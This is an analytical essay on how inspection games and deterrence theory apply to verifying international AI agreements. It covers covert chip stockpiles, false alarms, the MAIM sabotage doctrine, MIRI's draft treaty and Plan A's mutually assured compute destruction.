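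The verifier inspects with probability G ÷ (G + L), the deterrence threshold, which makes the state indifferent between violating and complying. The state violates with the probability q that makes the verifier indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. At that probability, the expected harm from not inspecting, 20q, equals the cost of inspecting, 1, so q is 5%. Because q does not depend on G or L, a heavier penalty does not change how often the state violates.

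If G and L are equal, the verifier inspects half the time. If the parties raise the penalty to nine times the gain, the verifier inspects only 10% of the time and the state still violates 5% of the time. Undetected violations rise from 2.5% to 4.5% of occasions. The verifier's average spending on inspections falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but its average harm from undetected violations rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so it is no better off. Halving the cost of inspections would help more, because it would halve the violation rate.

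Similarly, Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, shows that a verifier uses better technology less often, one of several paradoxes of information the paper derives. (Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour analysed related arms-control games in the same decade.) The simple game shows how this can happen. If the threshold is 40% and each inspection has a 50% chance of revealing a violation, the verifier has to inspect 80% of the time to keep the state indifferent, and the state violates 10% of the time. With perfect inspections, those figures fall to 40% and 5%. But if the threshold were 60%, a verifier whose inspections missed violations half the time could not deter the state even by inspecting constantly.

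Government leaders do not decide at random, so the 5% is easier to accept as the verifier's uncertainty about what the state will do, or as an average over many occasions. A more serious objection is that compliance is much more common than a model built around cheating suggests. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter from a book on inspection models, observes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases and argues that this should influence what inspectors do.

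### Announcing the inspection rate

The odd result disappears if the verifier can publicly commit to an inspection rate beforehand. Michael Maschler introduced this idea, called inspector leadership, in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general proof for games with two choices on each side.

In the example with L nine times G, suppose the verifier commits to inspecting 11% of the time. A violation now has an expected value of 0.89G − 0.11 × 9G, or −0.1G, so the state always complies. The verifier's expected loss is 0.11 instead of 1. In theory, the verifier could lower the rate to 10%, where the state is indifferent between complying and violating. Von Stengel shows that the state would still comply in equilibrium, because the verifier could otherwise secure compliance by raising the rate slightly. The state is no worse off than in the game without commitment,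 since its expected payoff is zero in both.

Heavier penalties now reduce how often the verifier has to inspect. The equilibrium without commitment is therefore no reason to avoid heavy penalties, but it does show what could happen if a verifier responded to them by inspecting less.

The verifier must commit to inspections in advance because it would prefer to skip them if it expected full compliance. A legislature that has seen ten years of clean reports may also cut the inspection budget. Von Stengel describes the remedy as a roulette wheel, a random device whose probabilities the other side can check. The parties to a compute agreement could draw the random numbers jointly and fund the inspections several years ahead, so that nobody would have to decide each time whether an inspection was worthwhile.

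The verifier should also set the rate well above its best estimate of the threshold. If the true threshold is 30% and the verifier commits to 31%, its average loss is 0.31. If it commits to 29%, the state violates every time and the average loss rises to about 14.5. A safety margin adds little to the loss in this example because the loss from an inspection is small compared with the loss from an undetected violation. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) studies a verifier that does not know what the other side values, and describes an earlier approach that aimed for the greatest "excess deterrence".

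### A fixed number of visits

Treaties often give inspectors a yearly quota of visits. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, solved a game that models this kind of limit. The verifier has m inspections to spread over n periods, and the state, which can count the inspections, wants to violate once. An inspection catches a violation only if both fall in the same period.

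The difficulty is that the state can violate safely after the last inspection. According to von Stengel, the state's expected gain, as a share of G, is

C(n − 1, m) ÷ [b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m − 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where b is L ÷ G and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. With three inspections in twelve months and a loss equal to the gain, this is 165 ÷ (1 + 12 + 66 + 220), or 55%.

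In Maschler's version of the game, where the verifier commits to its random schedule, the state complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out. The formula then gives the share of years in which the state violates.

| Inspections a year | Share of years with a violation, L equal to G | Share of years with a violation, L nine times G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52% |
| 3 | 55% | 7% |
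| 6 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 9 | 1.4% | nearly 0% |

A treaty could avoid this weakness by fixing the average frequency of inspections instead of their exact number, an extension that von Stengel suggests. If the verifier tosses a coin each month to decide whether to inspect, it makes six visits a year on average, and the state can never rule out a visit. When L equals G, the chance of inspection stays at the threshold all year, whereas a quota of six leaves an opportunity to cheat in 18% of years. The verifier would need some spare staff, because it would have to make ten or more visits in about 2% of years.

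Dresher assumes that an inspection reveals a violation only while it is happening. This fits a forbidden run on declared chips, which could be over in a day and a half. Chips missing from a data centre are still missing at the next inspection, so a yearly quota of inspections is less of a problem for detecting their removal. The state could still remove them after the year's last inspection and use them until the first one of the next year.

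Von Stengel extends the game to states that want to violate several times, with a different reward for each violation. For example, the last theft of plutonium might be worth the most because it completes a bomb. He finds that the verifier can use the same random schedule however many violations it has missed, so it does not need to know that number. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the state would have gained from it. Governments would find such penalties hard to arrange for a covert training run, since the final weeks could be worth far more to the state than the months before them.

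### False alarms

Inspectors can also mistake compliance for a violation. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as a statistical test whose subject can act strategically, and applies the method to inventory accounting and to checking the data a state reports. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the state to act legally.

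Let α be the false-alarm probability, and suppose the parties punish every alarm equally because they cannot tell which ones are genuine. Complying then costs the state αL on average instead of nothing, and the deterrence threshold rises to

p = (G + αL) ÷ (G + L).

If α is 5% and L is nine times G, the threshold is 14.5% instead of 10%. Raising the penalty further brings the threshold closer to 5% but never below it. A test that flags honest and dishonest states equally often gives a state no reason to be honest, however severe the penalty.

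In the earlier accounting example, a verifier with a 5% false-alarm probability and a standard error of 2% in its accounts has a 13% chance of noticing that 20,000 H100e are missing. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to be about 11 times the gain. With a standard error of 1% it would have to be about 3.5 times the gain, and with 0.5% it would have to be 0.6 times.

The verifier could instead tolerate more false alarms. If it accepted a 20% false-alarm rate with the 2% error, its chance of detection would rise to 37%, and a penalty of 3.8 times the gain would deter cheating. But an honest state would then lose an average of 0.76G a year to false accusations, compared with 0.57G under the stricter alarm level and heavier penalty. A state that expected to lose more from false accusations than it gained from the agreement would refuse to sign. Investigating alarms before punishing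 anyone is better for both sides, and *Inspector Leadership* notes that both have an interest in avoiding false alarms. If investigation clears every honest state, the threshold returns to G ÷ (G + L).

*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that if the timing of an alarm does not matter, the overall probabilities of false alarm and missed detection are enough to choose the best test. If the game has no fixed end and both sides discount the future, the verifier can instead use average run lengths, which are the average times until an alarm when the state is honest and when it cheats. These run lengths describe the performance of a sequential test such as Page's.

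Better verification can make an individual alarm harder to interpret. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill uses a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system may deter more violations and cause fewer false alarms, although American officials wanted unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of states cheat under a system that catches half of the cheaters and wrongly flags 10% of honest states. An alarm is then correct 56% of the time. A better system catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags only 5% of honest states, and as a result only 2% of states cheat. Its alarms are correct just 27% of the time, so a government that judged the two systems by how often their alarms were correct would choose the worse one.

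### A solved game for an AI pause

Few papers have applied these models to AI agreements. The most detailed, *Agreements Have a Clock* by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a pause between two powers, one of them six months ahead in AI. Both stop research that makes their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either can secretly resume the banned research, and if its rival finds out in time, the rival can restart its own.

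In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival responds in time, so the deterrence threshold is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. To have a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance within that time, the monitors need an average of 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to discover one.

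Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from avoiding the race. At the cost Gan assumes, this limits monitoring to 0.056 findings a month. The agreement is possible only if the rate needed for deterrence is below that limit.

The detection rate needed for deterrence rises during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster. A secret programme started after 12 months of compliance could let the country behind catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after 24 months could do so in 5.7 months. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, deterrence costs more than the countries will pay. In a pause planned to last 36 months, that happens in month 18.9.

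| Change to the example | Last month in which both could support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The country behind has as much compute as its rival | never |

The dates depend on invented payoffs. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and calls the national values illustrative. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Even when the pause is possible, a race is also an equilibrium. The finding that response time shrinks as compute grows is more robust than any of the estimates in months, and it suggests that limiting chip production would make a pause easier to sustain.

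At Gan's deterrence threshold of 32%, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, its rivals would need 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay for. Governments that trust their estimates of G and L might accept the 32%, but a government that feared it had misjudged its rival would want a much better chance of stopping a violation.

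*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security features built into AI chips, uses a simpler model. It compares types of agreement by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the AI race. The paper considers agreements based on verification likely to be more stable, even though a state could abandon one suddenly, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This assumes that the agreement addresses the risks that motivated it. The paper also argues that the more an agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more a defector has to lose.

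### When monitoring exposes a state to attack

Both cost and security concerns limit monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman say earlier work on verification design, including Wittman's and Kilgour's, ignored this problem.

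In their model, one state could arm secretly and the other monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring has to be good enough to deter secret arming, which sets a minimum similar to the deterrence threshold. There is also a maximum, because if monitoring reveals too much of military value, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible.

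Suppose a state is deterred from cheating only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. Satellites give the verifier a 15% chance, announced visits to declared data centres 40%, and short-notice access to any building 80%. Only the last is enough, so if the state considers it too dangerous to accept, there is no deal. But a penalty three times the gain from cheating would lower the threshold to 25%, and announced visits would then be enough. Heavier penalties can allow less intrusive inspections, as long as the state believes that others would impose them.

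Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring posed no danger to security, a deal would always be possible, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With enough access, the monitoring state would see cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, while both sides would save the cost of an arms race. The proof assumes that monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm. Gan assumes that monitoring is costly but leaves the danger to security out of the game, so a real agreement would have to satisfy the limits set by both cost and security.

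The historical evidence comes from three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The most successful limits of the period applied to large warships, which governments could count by spying. After 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.

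The problem is worse when inspectors have to look closely and when they could find other secrets in the process. To verify the use of AI chips, inspectors need detailed evidence of what the chips compute, and the same building may hold valuable model weights or military data. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and building a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could check confidential records without showing them to inspectors.

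Such methods might reveal less about each computation, but new monitoring technology does not always reveal less. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make arms control harder if they improve spying as well as monitoring. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

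Confidential computing would help least with covert projects. To find 20,000 undeclared chips, inspectors may have to enter buildings that the state says contain no AI chips, including military bases and intelligence facilities. A state might let inspectors count every chip in its commercial data centres, and so accept near-certain detection of a large diversion there, but refuse the searches needed for even a 50% chance of finding a covert project.

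## Whether penalties can deter when the prize is decisive

An inspection game assumes that a state is penalised if the verifier catches it cheating. This assumption fails if the forbidden AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because a state with such a lead could ignore sanctions and prevent attacks on its data centres. Other states would gain nothing by discovering the project after it had succeeded, so a penalty can deter only if they impose it before then.

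### The chance of stopping a project in time

Under the basic deterrence threshold, a state complies if the detection probability is above G ÷ (G + L), where G is its gain from cheating unseen and L its loss if caught. With a decisive prize, detection by itself isn't enough. Other states have to discover the project early, believe the evidence and respond effectively. The probability that they do all three is

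P = t × c × r,

where t is the chance of timely detection, c is the chance that governments find the evidence convincing once they have it, and r is the chance that their response stops the project once they have decided to act.

If each of these is 90%, P is 73%, and the project succeeds 27% of the time. Cheating is then a bad bet only if the prize is worth less than about 2.7 times the loss (0.73 ÷ 0.27). A government that looked only at the 90% chance of detection would think it could deter cheating for a prize worth up to nine times the loss.

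| Prize compared with the loss | Required chance of stopping the project | Required chance for each step, if all are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 79% |
| 2.7 times | 73% | 90% |
| 9 times | 90% | 96.5% |
| 99 times | 99% | 99.7% |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 99.97% |

In the lower rows, a prize about ten times as large cuts the tolerable chance of missing a violation to a tenth. If a government believes no penalty could outweigh the prize, only certain detection would deter it, and no verifier can guarantee detection.

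The example state's 145-day training run had a 15% chance of timely discovery when the verifier had a 50% chance of finding it each year. If c and r are both 90%, P is 12%, and the loss would have to be more than seven times the prize to deter cheating. A project that takes 13 years, as in *AI 2040*, had an 87% chance of discovery in the earlier illustration. Even if discovery on any day counts as timely, P is then 71%, so the loss deters cheating only if the prize is worth no more than 2.4 times as much.

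The three steps also compete for time. A government can wait for more convincing evidence, but the project continues in the meantime. If the government acts at once on a single spy's report, its allies may not believe it. With t and r at 90% and c at only 50%, P is 41%. Raising the chance of detection to 99% would lift P to just 45%, whereas raising c to 90% would lift it to 73%. Agreeing in advance on what counts as proof could therefore raise P more than adding another satellite. The outside critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lacks this kind of decision procedure, although the plan describes in detail how governments would watch the chips.

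### The case that penalties fail

Other states' promise to punish a violation is weakest when they most need to keep it. If they have already stopped the violator's project, further punishment costs them money and protects them only by discouraging the next violation. If the project is close to success, attacking it means fighting a state that may soon be unbeatable. A government planning to cheat can foresee both situations, and the weak reactions Iklé warned about would encourage it.

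A state may also cheat out of fear. The inspection games gave compliance a value of zero, but a compliant state runs the risk that a rival will cheat and win. If F is the expected loss from that risk, the deterrence threshold rises to

p = (G + F) ÷ (G + L).

If F is greater than L, the threshold is above 100%, so even certain detection would not deter the state. It would rather get caught than wait for its rival to win. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of a proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage, makes a similar argument without the formula. It argues that states would be extremely motivated if they believed a rival might reach superintelligence first.

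Fear can lead to war as well as to cheating. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why states sometimes fight even though a bargain would leave both sides better off. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future power, but nothing can force it to keep the promise once it has that power, so its rival may prefer to attack while it still can. A decisive AI system would be an extreme case, because the state that built it might never again need to bargain with anyone.

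Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, apply this logic to a state that can invest secretly in military power. If its rival can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state and there is no war. If the rival can't, the state may be tempted to present it with a finished weapon, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

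The larger the prize, the less sure a rival needs to be that a covert project exists before attacking it is worthwhile. Suppose the rival would suffer harm H if the project succeeded, and harm K from launching an attack that was sure to stop it. Attacking is then worthwhile if the rival thinks the chance that the project exists is greater than K ÷ H. This threshold is 50% if H is twice K, and 1% if H is 100 times K.

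A decisive prize makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes rivals respond faster. This faster response helps deterrence only if rivals can tell a cheat from a compliant state. If they attack whenever they think there is a 1% chance that a state is cheating, 99 of every 100 states they attack could be innocent, and a state that expects to be attacked whether or not it cheats has little reason to comply.

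### How decisive the prize would be

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could gain total dominance over its rivals. The state could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such AI scientists to emerge through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one.

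Fearon takes the opposite view in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other's weapons even after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work). He worries more that it could give more actors access to weapons of mass destruction and undermine societies from within. If he is right, a state that won the AI race would still have to fear retaliation, so penalties would still have some deterrent effect after its project had succeeded.

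Both positions depend on how much AI could speed up weapons research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. A navy would also have to build the new sensors and spread them over an ocean, which would give other states more time to react than the research alone. None of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence that they could predict the outcome.

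This uncertainty affects the cheat too. A government has to allow for the chance that its project will produce nothing decisive and the chance that its own engineers will lose control of the system. The effective prize is

(chance of controlled success × G) − (chance of losing control × X),

where X is the harm that an uncontrolled system would do to the state that built it. The next table assumes that a decisive lead is worth 100 times the penalty for getting caught. In the first four rows, losing control is as bad as winning is good.

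| What the state believes about its project | Effective prize | Required chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to succeed | 100 | 99% |
| 90% success, 10% loss of control | 80 | 98.8% |
| 10% success, otherwise no result | 10 | 91% |
| 10% success, 5% loss of control, otherwise no result | 5 | 83% |
| 90% success, 10% loss of control, but the loss is ten times as bad | less than zero | none needed |

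If leaders doubt they would succeed, the detection probability needed to deter them falls. A small risk of losing control barely lowers it unless they think losing control would be far worse than victory would be good. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. A leader who accepted the 10% figure and gave extinction ten times the weight of victory would not want to build the system at all, but one who gave them equal weight would be almost as tempted as a leader who saw no danger.

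If the project falls short of a decisive lead, other states can still punish the violator afterwards, but this does little to deter a state gambling on a huge prize. In the third row of the table, a 50% chance of late punishment after an unsuccessful project would lower the required probability only from 90.9% to 90.5%.

The threat to resume development could deter more, because it makes the loss grow with the prize. Suppose the agreement collapses when the state gets caught, and its rival then has a 50% chance of winning the race. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, L rises from 1 to 51, and the required detection probability falls from 99% to 66%. The threat is credible if the rival has kept enough chips to match the violator's training run quickly.

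But the same rivalry gives a compliant state reason to fear that its rival will cheat and win first. If the state puts the chance of that at 20%, F is 20 and the required probability rises to 79%. Carrying out the threat would also restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens a state with losses greater than its gains, while deterrence by denial convinces it that the attempt would fail. In the deterrence formula, punishment increases L and denial increases P.

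Denial is better suited than punishment to a decisive prize because no penalty is likely to match the value of permanent dominance. But a state that faces only denial risks little by trying. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 20,000 would cost around $625 million. Suppose the state loses only that sum if others stop its project, and that it values a decisive lead at only $1 trillion. Other states would then need a 99.94% chance of stopping the project to deter the attempt.

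Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object to deterrence by sabotage on the grounds that a state loses essentially as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it. It loses the programme either way, so it might as well try. This argument leaves out the money the state would save by not starting, but that saving is small next to the prize.

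According to MIRI, strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, provided that the defender can make failure nearly certain. If sabotage only delays a project, the defender has to add punishments such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which raises the risk of a wider war.

### Threatening to disable rival projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that no great power would stand by while a rival gained sole control of superintelligence. Each would prepare to sabotage the other's project. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists methods ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to strikes on chips and power supplies. Each side would know the other was prepared to do this, so both would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

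The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power refrains from attacking because the victim would retaliate. MAIM instead relies on attacking the project before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it therefore doesn't require reliable retaliation, or even that the victim know who carried out the sabotage.

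*Refining MAIM* tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. The state being deterred must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rivals must have the capability and the will to carry out their threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh the state's gain. The state must also respond to costs and benefits. MIRI considers the red line the weakest part of MAIM.

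Hendrycks's example of a red line is fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. Developers will probably reach that point gradually, as AI takes over more of their work, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which is a clear line to respond to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. That is a fair answer to the claim that a threat must be exact. But a rival may not be able to tell from outside whether people or machines are running a laboratory's research, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

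They also disagree about how fast an intelligence recursion would be. MIRI thinks it might be too fast for rivals to notice and stop, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Suppose rivals have a 50% chance of discovering a recursion in any month and need two weeks to act. If the recursion takes six months to produce a decisive system, they have a 98% chance of discovering it in time. If it takes one month, the chance is 31%, and if it takes two weeks, the chance is zero.

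Sabotage may also do too little damage. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Destroying the same share of 20,000 hidden chips would lengthen a 145-day training run by 18 days. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. As MIRI acknowledges, this is a small sample, and players in an exercise don't face the consequences of a real attack.

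Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are more fragile than this suggests, because they depend on huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, on companies with lax security, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. These are good reasons to think sabotage could slow an open race, but they apply much less to a covert project that already has its 20,000 chips and has spread them over twenty ordinary buildings.

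Another objection is that MAIM is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that states would need inspections first, to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja envisage starting with spying and adding inspections later. Spying could plausibly give states enough information about large commercial laboratories to know when to act, but it may not improve the verifier's low odds of detecting a small covert project.

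Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would help even if it failed to stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend money protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Rehman and colleagues worry that a government could attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as normal could also make governments more willing to attack on weak evidence.

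### Graduated enforcement in the MIRI agreement

MIRI instead proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Its draft treaty does this by banning undeclared clusters, so other states could respond to an illegal collection of chips without proving that anyone had used it for dangerous research.

The treaty's responses escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to attacks. In a later discussion of covert projects, MIRI says both denial and punishment could play a role. Sanctions are punishment, while inspections, export controls and attacks on data centres are mainly denial.

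MIRI does not expect the chip controls to find every chip. The discussion includes a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. At the speed assumed for the example state, 10,000 H100e would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days, and 500,000 would finish it in six days. Because such runs may finish too quickly for sanctions to work, the treaty also relies on slowing the research that a covert project would need.

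The author's gut estimate is that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. A threefold improvement each year would fall to about 1.4-fold. In the simplified calculation for *AI 2040*, a covert project with 500,000 chips would then need about 12 years instead of five. At the detection rates assumed there, the overall chance of discovery would rise from 70% to 86%.

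This part of the treaty is also the least developed. MIRI has not settled how to define the banned research or how to verify a ban. Limiting chips would not be enough, because about two-thirds of the recent innovations in a study MIRI cites needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The treaty would therefore let developers use only approved techniques in monitored training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so that a covert project couldn't test its ideas at scale on declared chips, though it could still test them on hidden ones. Watching 500 people would also achieve little if AI systems could do the research, which is one reason MIRI wants an agreement soon.

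MIRI calls its approach to enforcement "verification at gunpoint". If a state can't convince other governments that it has stopped dangerous development, they will demand more intrusive inspections and, as a last resort, destroy its means of building superintelligence. This shifts the burden of proof to the inspected state, so other governments can act without first finding a secret project. It is also harsh on an honest state, which can't prove that it has no hidden chips.

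Such a threat would be much less credible between two nuclear powers than against a country with a small AI industry and few allies. MIRI answers that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to stop it. But a state that shared this belief would not want to build superintelligence, so it would hardly need deterring. Deterrence is hardest if the potential cheat thinks it could control a superintelligence while the states that would have to risk war are unsure how dangerous the system is.

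Other governments would also have to guess how much time they had. MIRI discusses a supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to find out how far the covert project could get. This would give governments some evidence about breakout time. The discussion expresses mixed feelings about the idea, because such a project would develop the capabilities that the treaty is meant to prevent.

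### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A relies on a physical form of denial. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one side broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

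*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains the choice of countries. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two sides might fight over them, one might successfully defend its own, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. The United States could not hold a site in Mongolia against China, so it would destroy the equipment as it left to keep China from capturing it. Both countries would then fall back on smaller stocks of chips kept in "cold storage", in proportions similar to those before the deal.

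Plan A needs a threat this drastic because it lets the world keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's own figures that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, would go about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

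Forethought's three objections correspond to t, c and r, except that the second step now depends on what the other side is willing to do as well as what it believes. The other side has to detect a violation quickly, choose to destroy the data centres, and destroy them before the violator can finish or copy its work. If an explosion takes 15 days and the other side needs three to act, it has 12 days to discover the violation. To have a 90% chance of discovering it in that time, it needs a 17% chance each day. In 2040, the whole explosion would take less than the three days needed to act.

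Forethought is most worried about whether a government would respond to a violation. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages a first strike. Here it could discourage a government from punishing a violation, because its rival would destroy its data centres in return. Suppose the United States defects, and China thinks an open race carries a 60% risk of disaster. Destroying the American data centres would reduce the risk only to 40%, because the United States has already copied its most advanced model elsewhere. China would respond if it considered disaster ten times as bad as losing its own data centres, but not if it considered disaster only three times as bad.

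China would have a further reason to hesitate. By 2040 the plan would give it about 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. The stocks in cold storage would be 8% Chinese and 80% American, so destroying everything else would leave China with a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half. The chip factories and robots within each other's reach would also have to be destroyed, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought thinks that by then this could mean destroying most of the physical economy, and doubts that either government would do it.

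It suggests removing the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. But a system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 10% chance of destroying them by mistake within ten years. Withholding the encrypted messages looks like a better first step, since the chips could presumably start again if the alarm proved false. This would fail if the violator had secretly disabled the mechanism.

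In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign countries with their own interests, and argues that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make a deal stable. A third AI power would complicate enforcement. If Europe built some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, and Forethought points out that China and Europe could cheat together.

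Forethought leans towards pausing the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly instead. Rivals would then have longer to respond if the deal collapsed, because fewer chips would make an open breakout slower. However, better software could leak to covert projects. Plan A protects against that violation, since slower software progress makes a small covert project weaker.

### The assumptions in dispute

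People who disagree about whether deterrence can work mostly differ over what happens before and after a verifier finds hidden chips. They may agree on how likely the verifier is to find them.

| Assumption | Favours deterrence | Undermines deterrence | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of success | Nuclear forces survive | AI can disable them | Expert opinion and hypothetical cases |
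| Time from first warning to success | Months or years | Days or weeks | Rates of algorithmic progress, simulations |
| Effect of a response | It stops the project for years | It causes a short delay | Stuxnet, tabletop exercises, past strikes |
| Leaders' fear of losing control | Strong | Weak | Surveys of researchers, a few interviews |
| Expected life of the agreement | Decades | A few years | Past arms control treaties |

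The most concrete evidence concerns how long agreements last. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let the last limits lapse in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. It also gives the author's own estimate of around 20% for the risk that a covert project overtakes the legal ones or is on course to do so.

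These estimates are personal judgements, but they suggest a motive for cheating that the inspection game leaves out. If an agreement has a 50% chance of failing within ten years and the risk is the same every year, it has a 59% chance of failing before a 13-year covert project is complete. A state might therefore hide chips to get a head start when the agreement ends, even if it doesn't expect to gain a decisive lead before then. A head start would be a much smaller prize than a decisive lead, so ordinary penalties might deter a state from hiding chips for this purpose. But other governments would have to discover the chips while the agreement and its penalties were still in force.

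The time available also depends on what a government accepts as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja count from the start of fully automated research, while MIRI would count from the first illegal cluster of chips. MIRI's warning may come years before anything dangerous happens, but a military response to a few hidden servers is harder to justify. Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, when governments could misjudge each other. A pause would lengthen that period, so its inspections would have to remove more uncertainty than the delay added.

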